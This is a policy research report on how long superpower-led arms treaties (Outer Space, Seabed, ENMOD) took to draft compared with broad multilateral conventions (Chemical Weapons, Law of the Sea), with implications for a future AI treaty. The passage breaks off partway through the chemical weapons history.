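# How Long Superpower-Led and Broad Multilateral Treaties Take to Draft, and What This Means for an AI Treaty

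## The two groups of treaties and how negotiating time is counted

The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of the Outer Space Treaty, the Seabed Treaty and the Environmental Modification Convention, and each treaty took between six months and two and a half years to negotiate. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Law of the Sea Convention, which many states drafted together, took about a decade or more.

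The Outer Space Treaty bars its parties from placing nuclear weapons in orbit, on the Moon or on other celestial bodies, according to the one-line summary in *Outer Space Treaty*, a page by the American nuclear-security group NTI. The Seabed Treaty bars states from putting nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. The Environmental Modification Convention forbids the hostile use of techniques that alter the natural environment, such as steering storms, if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and requires any state that has them to destroy them under international inspection. The Law of the Sea Convention has by far the widest scope of the five. It settles how far a coastal state's waters reach, which ships may pass through them,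 who may fish and drill there, and who may mine the deep ocean floor.

The gap matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because some researchers expect AI to match or exceed people at most mental work within a few years. If they are right, a treaty that took ten years to write would be finished after the systems it covers had been built.

### The stages of a treaty

Before governments draft a treaty, they usually settle part of its content through debates, resolutions or earlier talks. The United Nations' *Analytical Review of the Process* (1985), a study of how the UN makes treaties, describes one common form of this groundwork. The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, adopts a declaration on a subject and only later a treaty. The declaration can guide the drafters, or let governments try out a principle before they bind themselves to it. The Universal Declaration of Human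 Rights preceded the human rights covenants in this way. The Assembly has sometimes insisted on this order. According to a companion UN survey of the same period, it postponed draft conventions on freedom of information and on religious intolerance when they reached it before any declaration had.

A government, a secretariat or an expert then writes a first draft, though the timing varies widely. The International Labour Organisation (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, includes precise wording in the questionnaire it sends out at the beginning. The Hague Conference on Private International Law, which writes treaties on cross-border legal disputes, waits until its experts' second meeting so that early wording does not rule out options. The next step is tabling, in which a state or group formally submits a draft to the negotiating body, and from then on delegates debate a specific text.

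Negotiation of the text ends when the treaty is adopted. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines adoption as the formal act that establishes the form and content of the treaty. Adoption does not bind any state. The treaty then opens for signature. For most major treaties, a state that signs shows it is willing to continue toward ratification and must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies, normally after its parliament or another domestic authority has approved. A state that never signed can join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. The treaty enters into force, and starts to bind the states that have ratified it, usually after a set number of ratifications. Some treaties also add a waiting period or require certain kinds of state to be among the ratifiers.

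These last stages can be very slow. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs treaties, dates from 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980.

### Choosing a clock

With this many stages, the length of a negotiation depends heavily on where the count begins and ends. In an invented example, the General Assembly first debates the towing of icebergs in March 2000 and adopts a declaration of principles in March 2004. Little happens until September 2008, when two governments submit a joint draft treaty. The Assembly adopts the treaty in March 2009, and it enters into force in March 2010, once twenty states have ratified it.

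| Count begins at | Time to adoption | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| First debate | 9 years | 10 years |
| Declaration of principles | 5 years | 6 years |
| Tabling of the joint draft | 6 months | 18 months |

All six figures are correct, so people can quote the six months to argue that treaties are quick or the ten years to argue that they are slow.

Estimates for the Outer Space Treaty span much the same range. Galloway (1997), in *The United States and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*, counted ten years from the first satellite in 1957, because states had been working out the treaty's principles, and complying with them, well before anyone wrote the treaty down. *SPS International Agreements*, a Space Studies Institute study of the law for solar power satellites, gives about five years, starting from the first proposals for a declaration in 1962. That figure is right only if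 the count ends when the treaty entered into force in 1967, since the time to adoption was a little over four years. Counting from the first draft treaties, in the middle of 1966, gives about six months. Every draft treaty text and amendment in the online collection of negotiating records kept by UNOOSA, the UN's office for outer space affairs, dates from 1966.

In this report, drafting time runs from the first formal draft to adoption, or from the formal start of talks if there is no draft yet. This is the most useful measure for comparing treaties because both dates are usually on the public record and delegates spend the time between them agreeing on the text. UN lawyers used nearly the same definition in their review, counting negotiation from the first draft provisions to formal adoption, though they acknowledged that real bargaining often begins earlier and continues afterwards. Drafting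 time excludes ratification, a different process that depends on domestic politics in each country.

The count of negotiating time leaves out groundwork and private talks, which affects the two groups unequally. If two governments spend a year settling a draft between themselves before submitting it, that year is not counted, so superpower-led drafting looks faster than it was. The rule for talks without a draft makes the Law of the Sea Convention look slower by comparison. Most UN treaty conferences work from a text that another body has prepared, and the United Nations review names the law of the sea conference as the notable exception. Its drafting time therefore includes the work of producing a first text.

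So comparing six months with a decade somewhat overstates the difference. Counting the groundwork would not eliminate it, however, because the slow treaties also had groundwork. The General Assembly adopted its declaration of principles on the deep seabed in 1970, and governments were still negotiating the corresponding treaty when the UN lawyers finished their review ten years later.

Neither group's negotiating times are extreme compared with those of other treaties. The ILO and the Hague Conference both work to a timetable. The ILO's usual procedure takes up to 30 months, and the Hague Conference's cycle takes slightly more than four years. The UN has no such timetable, and its human rights treaties have taken from a little over a year to a decade or more, counted over the entire process.

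### The negotiating bodies

Three kinds of forum produced the five treaties. The Outer Space Treaty came from the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which the General Assembly set up in the late 1950s, and in particular from its Legal Subcommittee. Every member of the committee also sits on the subcommittee, and in 1966 there were 28 members (Dembling 1997, *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*).

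The United Nations survey describes how the subcommittee worked by about 1980. It met for four weeks each spring. After some opening speeches, the whole membership took a few minutes to turn itself into a working group, which met in private and kept no summary record. Delegates then went through the rival drafts provision by provision, wrote down what they agreed on, and put the rest in square brackets. When they got stuck, a few of the delegations most concerned talked separately. The result went to the full committee in the summer and then to the General Assembly, where states outside the committee could comment and a resolution completed the work. A dispute that wasn't settled in the spring waited for the summer meeting, and if it wasn't settled there, it could easily wait another year.

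The Geneva disarmament committee negotiated the Seabed Treaty, the Environmental Modification Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It reports to the General Assembly but runs its own affairs. It was called the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (ENDC) from 1962 to 1969, the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (CCD) from 1969 to 1978, and the Committee on Disarmament from 1979 (Conference on Disarmament, 1984). It took its present name, the Conference on Disarmament, in 1984.

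The ENDC had five members from each of the two Cold War alliances and eight from outside them, including India, Mexico and Sweden. France never took its seat. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the ENDC and the CCD, according to *Conference on Disarmament*, a page by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will. Because the co-chairmen also led the two blocs, a text they had agreed on already had the support of both bloc leaders when it reached the other delegations. That arrangement ended with the CCD. The committee that replaced it had 40 members, according to NTI's *Conference on Disarmament (CD)*, and its 1980 report to the United Nations shows that the chair rotated monthly, with Canada in February and China in March. The Seabed Treaty and the Environmental Modification Convention were negotiated during the co-chairmanship, while most of the work on the Chemical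 Weapons Convention came later.

The General Assembly convened a conference open to all states to negotiate the Law of the Sea Convention. Lawyers call this a plenipotentiary conference because the delegates have full powers to act for their governments. By default, two thirds of the states voting at such a conference can adopt a text. The law of the sea conference made voting harder by requiring delegates to exhaust every effort at general agreement before they voted on anything of substance.

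### Consensus, package deals and verification

Under a consensus rule, a text passes only if no participant formally objects. A government that dislikes a clause can let it through by staying silent, but any single member can also block the process at any stage. According to the report *Conference on Disarmament ends work for 1984*, the Conference sat for 24 weeks that year and could not agree even on a mandate for a group to consider a nuclear test ban.

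UN lawyers thought that consensus could slow treaty negotiations, and suggested it as one reason why the length of an outer space negotiation is "entirely indefinite". They also thought that it speeds up ratification, because governments ratify more readily when their objections have already been met. If so, consensus shifts some of the delay from after adoption to before it, and drafting time includes only the delay before adoption. Consensus cannot fully explain slow drafting, however, because the outer space committee also worked by consensus and produced the fastest of the five treaties.

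A package deal is a negotiation in which nothing is agreed until every issue is agreed. This lets states trade concessions. A country with a long coast might accept free passage for foreign warships in return for exclusive fishing rights, and neither bargain would survive alone. The United Nations secretariat of the law of the sea conference similarly said that the draft balanced rights against duties in a way that would probably not last if each state went its own way. The drawback is that one unsettled issue holds up all the settled ones, as deep seabed mining did at that conference.

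Verification is how parties check that others are keeping a treaty. In light verification, each state watches the others with its own ships and satellites and complains if it sees a suspected violation. In heavier verification, international inspectors enter factories, and the drafters have to decide who sends them, how much notice they give, and what the owner may keep covered. Each decision adds something to disagree about. Governments can also leave these questions out of the treaty. President Eisenhower proposed in 1960 that the UN verify all space launches in advance, as Galloway recounts, but the Outer Space Treaty contains no such system.

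### Why the contrast does not settle the cause

The two groups of treaties differ in who led the drafting, and also in subject, scope, verification requirements and the number of governments that wrote them. The three fast treaties were fairly narrow, required little inspection and were drafted under the lead of two governments. The slow ones were very broad or very intrusive, and many governments wrote them. Because there are only five cases and these differences mostly occur together, any one of them, or several combined, might explain the gap in negotiating time.

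The causation might even run partly the other way, because Washington and Moscow may have chosen to lead on subjects where they already expected to agree. In that case, their leadership would be more a sign that a treaty was easy than the reason it was quick.

Which of these explanations is true matters a great deal for an AI treaty. If the fast treaties were fast mainly because superpowers led them, a draft agreed between the United States and China might become a treaty within a year or two. If they were fast because they were narrow and needed little checking, the same two governments could sponsor an AI treaty with inspections and still be negotiating it ten years later.

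## How the outer space, seabed and environmental modification treaties were drafted

The United States and the Soviet Union led all three fast negotiations but used a different method for each. For the Outer Space Treaty, they submitted rival drafts on the same day and settled their differences partly in committee and partly in private. For the Seabed Treaty, they submitted rival drafts two months apart, merged them, and revised the joint text three times as other governments raised objections. For the Environmental Modification Convention, they spent about a year agreeing on a text between themselves, then submitted it as two identical drafts.

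| Treaty | First formal draft | Washington and Moscow agree on one text | General Assembly approves | Drafting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space | 16 June 1966 | 8 December 1966 | 19 December 1966 | 6 months |
| Seabed | 18 March 1969 | 7 October 1969 | 7 December 1970 | just under 21 months |
| Environmental Modification | August 1975 | August 1975 | 10 December 1976 | about 16 months |

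The sixteen-month figure for the Environmental Modification Convention excludes the private talks. The total is 29 months when counted from the July 1974 summit, where the two governments agreed to hold those talks. The "two and a half years" at the top of the range for the fast treaties comes from this longer count.

### The Outer Space Treaty

States had agreed on most of the Outer Space Treaty's content before anyone tabled a draft, mainly through two General Assembly resolutions of 1963. The resolution of 17 October called on all states to keep nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction out of orbit and off celestial bodies. The Soviet Union had earlier refused to restrict space to peaceful uses unless the United States gave up missile bases abroad. It dropped that condition after the two powers signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, according to the Federation of American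 Scientists (FAS) history of the treaty. The United States supported the resolution even though it had no verification clause, because officials estimated that American tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit.

The Declaration of Legal Principles followed on 13 December. It declared space free for all states to explore, ruled out national claims to it, made states responsible for their space activities and liable for damage, and asked them to help astronauts in distress. As a resolution it was not binding, but the treaty's drafters later reused much of its wording. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967), written by two NASA lawyers, traces the origin of each article. Articles I to III largely repeat the first four paragraphs of the Declaration, and Articles V to IX build on the other five. Article IV, the weapons ban, draws on the October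 resolution. Articles X to XII, on tracking stations, reports and visits to installations, had no basis in either text.

President Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966, the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko put forward four similar principles on 30 May, and both governments tabled full drafts on 16 June, less than six weeks after Johnson's proposal. The Soviet government at first wanted to wait for the General Assembly in the autumn, but it changed its mind on 17 June. Within a week the two governments had agreed that the Legal Subcommittee would meet from 12 July, as the United States preferred, in Geneva, as the Soviet Union preferred. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Fifty-Eighth Meeting* (1966) records that on the second day the Austrian delegate called the two texts very similar and the Japanese delegate thought their differences could be reconciled.

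The American and Soviet drafts differed most in scope. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. Several non-aligned and pro-Western governments preferred the Soviet version, and the United States soon accepted it. In return, the Soviet delegation agreed to consider the American articles on reporting and access. Delegates then debated the ban on national claims for only a few minutes. Discussion of the article on international law ended almost immediately because the American delegate accepted the Soviet wording. When the session ended on 4 August, the working group had accepted texts for Articles I to IX, with two points in Article IV still open.

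Delegates also saved time by leaving out detail. The subcommittee had spent much of 1964 and 1965 on separate treaties about returning astronauts and liability for damage from spacecraft, without finishing either. In Geneva it reduced each subject to a short statement of principle and left the details for later. States did not conclude the full liability convention until 1971. The same committee, led by the same two powers, was therefore much faster at writing down principles its members had already accepted than at writing detailed rules.

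Settling the remaining points took most of the time. Washington and Moscow reached full agreement by 8 December, 175 days after tabling their drafts and 126 days after the Geneva session. Few of those 126 days were spent in formal negotiation. The subcommittee met in New York from 12 to 16 September, and the work then moved into private talks.

Three of the late disputes were close to a solution by the end of the New York meetings or soon after:

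- On military equipment, the Soviet Union wanted to keep all of it off celestial bodies. The United States replied that the rockets carrying astronauts had themselves come out of military research. In the end Moscow accepted equipment for peaceful purposes, and Washington accepted a Soviet request to add "installations" to the list of forbidden military structures.
- On access, the United States wanted every base on the Moon open to visitors at all times, while the Soviet Union wanted reciprocity and an agreed time for each visit. The American delegation dropped "at all times" and offered a clause on reasonable advance notice, which drew on Japanese and Italian proposals.
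- On reporting, the United States wanted compulsory reports to the UN Secretary-General and the Soviet Union wanted voluntary ones. They settled on reports "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", a formula much like one in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959.

Tracking stations were much harder to agree on. The United States had agreements with 23 countries that let it track its spacecraft from their territory, as the Soviet delegate Platon Morozov complained in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-Third Meeting* (1966). The Soviet Union wanted any country that hosted one state's station to be required to offer equal facilities to others. Twelve governments joined the United States in opposing this, largely because a host has to settle sites, costs and foreign staff case by case. The Soviet delegation then refused to approve the articles on access and reporting until it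 had an answer on tracking, so even this quick negotiation ended as a small package deal. Talks among the two powers and the host countries broke the deadlock. The Soviet Union mostly gave way, since the final article only requires a host to consider requests on an equal basis and lets it refuse them.

The articles that built on earlier groundwork took under four weeks in committee, while those without it took nearly five months. This is good evidence that the 1963 resolutions sped up the treaty, but it isn't conclusive. The late articles also imposed heavier obligations on governments, which had to open their bases, hand over information or accept foreign equipment, and such clauses would probably have been slow to negotiate in any case.

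### The Seabed Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union at first disagreed about what a seabed treaty should ban. The Soviet draft of 18 March 1969 would have ended every military use of the sea floor beyond twelve miles from the coast and opened all installations there to inspection. The American draft of 22 May would have banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, beyond three miles. The United States had listening systems on the sea floor to detect submarines. According to FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, Washington regarded these as essential to its defence, and the Soviet draft would have outlawed them.

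American officials spent part of the two months between the drafts arguing over the treaty's terms. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin*, written by two White House officials for Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, summarizes the dispute. Keeny and Halperin expected the Joint Chiefs of Staff to oppose any treaty and lose, then press for a three-mile limit instead of twelve, a ban on fixed weapons only, a wider exempt zone off other countries' coasts, and no inspection clause. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which wanted the treaty, disagreed on all four points. Keeny and Halperin thought none was of overriding importance and predicted that Washington would have to compromise whatever it proposed first. Washington did compromise. The May draft had the three-mile limit and covered only fixed weapons, but by September Washington had accepted twelve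 miles and offered to delete the word "fixed".

Consulting the allies took very little time. On 13 May, the State Department's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969) instructed American diplomats to give the draft to the NATO governments for discussion the next day. A second meeting was planned for 19 May and a third, if needed, for 21 May, so that the United States could submit the draft by 22 May, the day before the Geneva committee went into recess. The telegram includes an apology for the rush, which came about because Washington did not want the session to end with only a Soviet draft submitted.

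The next round was faster still. The Soviet Union presented a new draft on 19 August that gave up total demilitarisation on condition that the United States accept the twelve-mile limit. Washington needed more than three weeks to prepare its answer, while other delegations stayed in Geneva past their usual recess. According to the State Department's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969), Washington sent the text to its NATO allies on Friday 12 September and asked for their approval on Monday 15 September. The allies had discussed the subject before, so the timetable was less unreasonable than it looks, and Washington was asking only for permission to negotiate on the basis of the text.

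As co-chairmen of the Geneva committee, Washington and Moscow tabled a joint draft on 7 October, less than seven months after the first Soviet draft. It took another fourteen months to revise the joint draft into one that other governments would accept. Their objections were mainly about coastal limits and verification.

Coastal limits were difficult to set because states disagreed about where their waters ended. Some claimed 200 miles, and governments had begun parallel talks at the UN on seabed resources. The joint draft avoided settling the question by borrowing its boundary from a 1958 convention, which put the outermost coastal zone at twelve miles, and by stating that nothing in the treaty would help or harm any state's claims. The American delegate, James Leonard, warned in the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fortieth Meeting*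 (1969) that without such a clause, the negotiators could get stuck in disputes over jurisdiction and resources and might never agree on an arms control measure.

On verification, coastal states wanted their rights protected, and smaller states doubted that they could check on activity on the seabed. The joint draft already let a state ask another party for help. Argentina, Canada and Mexico proposed further amendments at the UN in the autumn of 1969, and the United States supported them. The Soviet Union accepted nearly all of them only on 13 April 1970, after the United States had raised them at the General Assembly and again in Geneva in February. The State Department's *Telegram 55038 From the Department of State* (1970) asked for NATO's agreement by 21 or 22 April, again giving the allies about a week, and the co-chairmen tabled the revised draft on 23 April.

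On 7 December 1970 the General Assembly approved the treaty, by then in its third revision, by 104 votes to 2. El Salvador and Peru voted against it, and Ecuador and France abstained. Most of the delay came from waiting for one of the two powers to settle its own position, or for both to respond to governments outside their alliances. The cables suggest that NATO never seriously delayed the treaty.

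### The Environmental Modification Convention

American forces seeded clouds over Southeast Asia from 1966 to 1972 to make North Vietnamese supply routes impassable. In July 1973 the US Senate voted 82 to 10 for an international ban on using the environment as a weapon. A year later, at a summit in Moscow, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to hold talks on the subject.

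Before the talks began, American officials had to decide how broad a ban to propose. Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff set out the options in August 1974 (Guhin, in *Paper Prepared by Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*). The State Department and ACDA wanted to ban all hostile uses. The Defense Department wanted to ban only uses with long-term, widespread or especially severe effects, which would leave local rainmaking and fog control legal. Guhin recognized that with the narrower ban, the United States would be offering to ban everything except what it knew how to do and had already done. He also thought it would be much harder to persuade other governments to accept. He still recommended starting with it, because outsiders might never detect small-scale rainmaking and so could not verify compliance with a wider ban.

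Kissinger cared more about the setting for the negotiation. The Soviet Union had also proposed a UN resolution on environmental warfare, and in the State Department's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting* from that month, he described the private talks as "a device to block discussion of this issue at the UN". The two governments then held three rounds of talks in 1974 and 1975. According to the State Department's *Telegram 178 From the Mission to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1975), NATO allies received a letter about the talks in January 1975, after the discussions in Moscow had begun.

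In August 1975 the American and Soviet delegations in Geneva submitted identical drafts. The committee's report to the United Nations records that it agreed to set up a working group for 1976 to consider changes proposed by any delegation. A government that disliked the basic design therefore had to win a change to a text that Washington and Moscow only had to defend.

The design rested on the threshold of "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. An agreed understanding defines each word, and the FAS history of the convention reproduces the definitions:

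- Widespread effects cover an area of several hundred square kilometres.
- Long-lasting effects continue for months, or about a season.
- Severe effects cause significant harm or disruption to people, the economy, natural resources or other assets.

An effect has to meet only one of the three criteria: widespread, long-lasting or severe. Suppose an army seeds clouds for ten days to wash out a mountain road. The flooded area is too small to be widespread and the rain stops too soon to be long-lasting, so the convention bans the operation only if the loss of the road counts as severe, and two governments could easily disagree about that. The United States defended the threshold by pointing to a list of catastrophic phenomena that the committee had agreed would always exceed it. According to a statement in the State Department's bulletin, held by the Ford Library, the convention bans the hostile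 creation of any of these without exception.

The committee did most of its work in the spring and summer of 1976, so several of the sixteen months passed before intensive negotiation started. After a long debate, the General Assembly approved the convention on 10 December by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, which means that more than a quarter of the participating governments did not support it. This fits Guhin's warning that a limited ban would be hard to sell, although the totals do not show each government's reasons. Support was also much weaker than for the Outer Space Treaty, which was approved by acclamation, or the Seabed Treaty, which received 104 votes.

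### Influence for other governments

Van Eijk (2025), in *The exclusive making of space law*, drew on documents from 18 archives and argued that Washington and Moscow could make the Outer Space Treaty as they did because they kept most of the Third World out of the process. Space lawyers have often described that process as unusually inclusive, and the Legal Subcommittee did work by consensus. But some of the exclusion was formal, because the two powers and their allies negotiated the committee's membership, which did not grow between 1961 and 1973. By then, states had written most of the space treaties.

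Some members had a seat but could hardly take part. The United States and the Soviet Union set the date of the July 1966 Geneva session less than four weeks ahead, while foreign ministries were preparing for the General Assembly. Large delegations could cope, but Chad's ambassador to the UN was also its ambassador to the United States, and racial segregation made it hard for African embassies to house more staff in Washington or New York. Chad missed all the public meetings on the treaty in 1966, and Sierra Leone missed half of the subcommittee's. Because an absent government cannot object under a consensus rule, the chairman could record agreement without them.

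According to van Eijk, the United States consulted Britain, Canada and Australia first and most openly, and then a larger group of friendly governments. The Soviet Union consulted its own allies. India, Chad, Morocco and Sierra Leone were in neither group and saw drafts only in the meetings. India's delegate, Krishna Rao, told the subcommittee in July 1966 that other countries need not accept a provision simply because the two powers agreed on it. He had written a complete draft treaty, but the Lebanese delegate persuaded him not to submit it in case it upset the negotiations, and no copy has turned up.

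The last stage was especially rushed. The *New York Times* published the final text on 9 December, and the UN secretariat received it on 13 December. The General Assembly's First Committee, which debates security questions, got the text on 15 December, and the Assembly approved the treaty on 19 December. Governments outside the space committee therefore had four days, including a weekend, to consider the treaty, and no realistic chance to change it.

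Against this criticism, the records of all three treaties show that other governments did win changes. Developing countries moved the Outer Space Treaty's promise that exploration should benefit all countries, whatever their level of development, from the preamble into the binding text, as Dembling and Arons show. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, was behind the clause under which the Secretary-General passes on reports about space activities. Under the Seabed Treaty, a state that suspects a violation can ask others for help or turn to the UN. The 1976 talks on the Environmental Modification Convention added a committee of experts to look into suspected violations, as well as regular review conferences, which many delegations had asked for.

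These were real gains, but the two powers kept control of what each treaty banned. India wanted all of outer space reserved for peaceful purposes and did not get it. The working group left the threshold in the Environmental Modification Convention in place. Other governments' influence also depended on having something one of the powers needed. The twelve governments that defeated the Soviet tracking proposal succeeded partly because some of them had tracking stations on their land. All twelve were on van Eijk's list of governments that Washington briefed privately.

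Excluding some governments probably saved time, since the powers had fewer to satisfy before they could call a text agreed. But it can't be the main reason the Outer Space Treaty was drafted quickly, because the same closed committee had failed to finish its treaties on astronauts and liability in the two years before.

### Thin verification

All three treaties leave most of the checking to individual states. The Outer Space Treaty allows visits to bases on the Moon but does not provide for inspecting satellites or rockets, although its most important ban is on nuclear weapons in orbit. Arthur Goldberg, who led the American delegation, later told the Senate that for the foreseeable future it would be very hard to do anything forbidden on the Moon undetected. That was reasonable, since nobody had yet reached the Moon, but it gave little reason to think that a bomb on a satellite would be detected.

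During the Seabed Treaty negotiations, the Soviet Union offered more inspection than the United States wanted. Keeny and Halperin noted that it was awkward to ask for less inspection than Moscow would accept, and explained that the American military did not want Soviet inspectors examining its equipment on the sea floor. The treaty gives states a right to verify by observation, but no right of entry. American officials argued that a nuclear installation on the seabed would be large, slow to build and hard to hide, and that a country would gain too little from one or two weapons to risk cheating. This argument is fair for large fixed launchers but weaker for nuclear mines, which the treaty also bans.

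The Environmental Modification Convention has the weakest verification system of the three. A state with a complaint can consult the other party, ask for the committee of experts to meet, or go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each held a veto. Guhin reported in 1974 that nobody had studied verification in depth, because many of the techniques existed only as ideas and a detection system would have had little to detect.

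The drafters avoided disputes over inspection by leaving inspectors out. As a result, each treaty could work only if violations were easy to see or not worth committing.

### Did the powers give anything up?

A more damaging criticism is that the two powers banned only what neither of them wanted. If so, they agreed quickly because they gave up almost nothing, and the treaties are weak evidence of how fast the same governments could agree to give up something valuable.

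The best evidence for this comes from American records. When Kissinger asked what the narrower ban on environmental warfare would prohibit, his colleagues mentioned tidal waves and earthquakes, and he concluded that they were discussing "things that we are not presently capable of doing". One official joked that the United States could use an earthquake only if the enemy moved onto the fault first. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger informed Nixon that the Joint Chiefs preferred no limits but had told the White House that this ban would not seriously damage their military position.

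The other two treaties follow a similar pattern. In May 1969 the State Department assured its allies that the seabed ban would not affect surveillance systems or missile submarines, the two military uses of the deep sea that mattered most to Washington. The Outer Space Treaty reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes but not the space around the Earth, where both powers already had military satellites. Delegates from India, Japan, Brazil and elsewhere questioned the difference. Extending the restriction to that space would have required negotiating about those satellites, and the treaty would almost certainly have taken longer.

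There is also some evidence, though weaker, that the bans mattered. Military leaders seemed to think they had drawbacks. The Joint Chiefs preferred no limits on environmental warfare, and Keeny and Halperin expected them to oppose a seabed treaty. Neither superpower could be certain what the other was working on. A senior Pentagon official told Kissinger that he had no idea what the Soviet Union could do in environmental warfare, and Kissinger thought it possible, though unlikely, that Moscow had found something and wanted to stop the Americans from following. Given such uncertainty, a ban on a weapon that does not exist yet can still be worth having.

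The Environmental Modification Convention also covers more than the early American plans did, including the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere. Guhin's paper left the ionosphere out of all its options, although he thought that techniques for controlling it might one day have significant military uses. This is probably the clearest case in the three treaties of the powers giving up a military option that their own advisers thought might matter, though only in the distant future.

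Supporters of the treaties argued that a weapon is easier to ban before anyone has it. They did not claim that the powers were giving up weapons they relied on. The State Department warned in 1969 that a seabed agreement might become impossible once deployments had started. The Soviet delegate Alexei Roshchin made the same point when he presented the joint draft to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, saying that it is harder to stop an arms race than to keep one out of a new environment. On this view, the powers gave up little because they acted early, and that is no reason to dismiss the treaties. But it also means that the treaties were drafted quickly partly because armies, budgets and industries had not yet grown up around the weapons.

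## How the chemical weapons and law of the sea conventions were negotiated

Chemical weapons already had military, financial and industrial backing when governments tried to ban them. At the end of the Cold War, the Soviet Union still held about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 29,000, and civilian factories in many countries used some of the same ingredients to make plastics and inks. The law of the sea conference had to reconcile even more existing interests, including those of navies, fishing fleets, oil companies and landlocked states. Writing rules for all this took years, but delegates also spent long periods unable to settle the main disputes because a government whose consent they needed had not changed its position.

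### Chemical weapons before 1984

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let states make and store them, and about 40 governments reserved the right to use them in retaliation. The Geneva disarmament committee began discussing a complete ban in 1968. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide published by the UN's disarmament research institute, describes three drafts the committee received in the 1970s. The Soviet Union and its allies submitted one in 1972, modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention, with no international inspection. Japan suggested in 1974 that states start with a partial ban and widen it as verification improved. Britain's 1976 draft included on-site inspection but left the details vague.

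The committee never set up a group to negotiate any of these texts. The United States and the Soviet Union had promised a joint initiative at their 1974 summit, and *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*, by the British negotiator Kenyon, points out that joint drafts from the two powers had produced most of the committee's earlier treaties. But their private talks started only in 1976 and ended in 1980 without a draft, as relations between them worsened. The two powers had agreed on several provisions that later went into the treaty, including a ten-year period for destroying stocks, but the Soviet Union would accept inspections on request only if the state to be inspected could refuse them.

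In March 1980 the committee set up its own working group. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts twelve years of negotiations up to the treaty's adoption on 3 September 1992, which fits this starting point. ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, gives nearly twenty years. Counting from the first formal draft, in 1972, also gives about twenty, but no multilateral group worked on a text for the first eight, so twelve and a half years is the fairer figure for drafting time.

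Even that figure includes four years in which the group had no authority to write a treaty. According to *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by NACWC, the Indian agency that carries out the Convention, the group's mandate was to define the issues for later negotiation. The group drew up 18 "elements" of a treaty in 1981 and 24 in 1982.

### The rolling text

In March 1984, the UN confirmed that mustard gas and nerve agents were again in use, in the war between Iraq and Iran. In April, Vice-President George Bush presented a complete American draft of the treaty in Geneva. The same year, the Conference on Disarmament, as the committee was now called, turned the working group into a full negotiating committee. Its new mandate covered the whole treaty "except for its final drafting". Most delegations disliked that phrase because they took it as a sign of weak commitment, but it stayed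 until 1991 because the United States in particular opposed removing it.

Delegates recorded their work in a "rolling text", a draft that they updated at the end of each session. They entered agreed provisions as plain text and put square brackets around rival versions and any wording that even one delegation opposed. Governments put their reservations in footnotes. New language usually started in an informal paper, moved to an appendix for further work, and entered the draft itself once it had enough support. Kenyon dates the rolling text to the end of the 1983 session and Bernauer to 1984. Delegates agreed on its structure in 1984, taking it from the American draft, and barely changed it afterwards.

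The rolling text preserved earlier agreements between sessions, which mattered because ambassadors came and went during the negotiation. It was much less useful for ending disputes, because a delegation could keep its brackets in place for years without penalty. By 1991 the text was about 220 pages long, with roughly a fifth of it still in brackets or footnotes (Moss 2001, *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*).

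### Progress after changes in Moscow and Washington

The hardest dispute was over challenge inspection, in which one state demands an inspection of a suspicious site in another. The American draft of 1984 barred governments from refusing these inspections, but only at sites they owned or controlled. The United States chose this limit because its Constitution protects private property from unreasonable searches. The Soviet Union objected that most of the American chemical industry was private and would be exempt, while all of the Soviet industry would be open to inspection. In 1986 the United States extended its proposal to private firms that supplied the government, and Britain suggested a compromise under which a state could refuse an inspection in exceptional cases if it proved its compliance in another way.

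In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Conference that his country would accept mandatory challenge inspections. This was one of several times when a change in Moscow or Washington let delegates settle articles that had been stuck for years.

| Date | Change of position | What delegates then agreed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1984 | Washington submits a full draft with mandatory inspections | The structure of the common draft, in the same year |
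| January 1986 | Moscow offers to declare its stocks within 30 days of the treaty taking effect | Early declaration of where stocks are, almost unanimously, by 1987 |
| August 1987 | Moscow accepts challenge inspection without a right of refusal | Most of the provisions on scope, declarations and destruction of weapons, in 1987 |
| March 1988 | The two powers agree on what counts as a weapons factory and that all must be destroyed | Nearly complete provisions on factories, in 1988 |
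| May 1991 | Washington gives up retaliation and any reserve stock | An unconditional ban, in the summer of 1991 |

The events of 1989 support this reading. In January, 149 states met in Paris and called for the treaty to be finished quickly, and in Geneva the negotiating committee went from three working groups to five. Despite the public pressure and extra negotiating time, neither superpower brought the committee a new position on the main disputes, and Bernauer found no significant progress that year on any major political issue. Delegates did tidy the text, draft rules on confidential information and compare the results of practice inspections.

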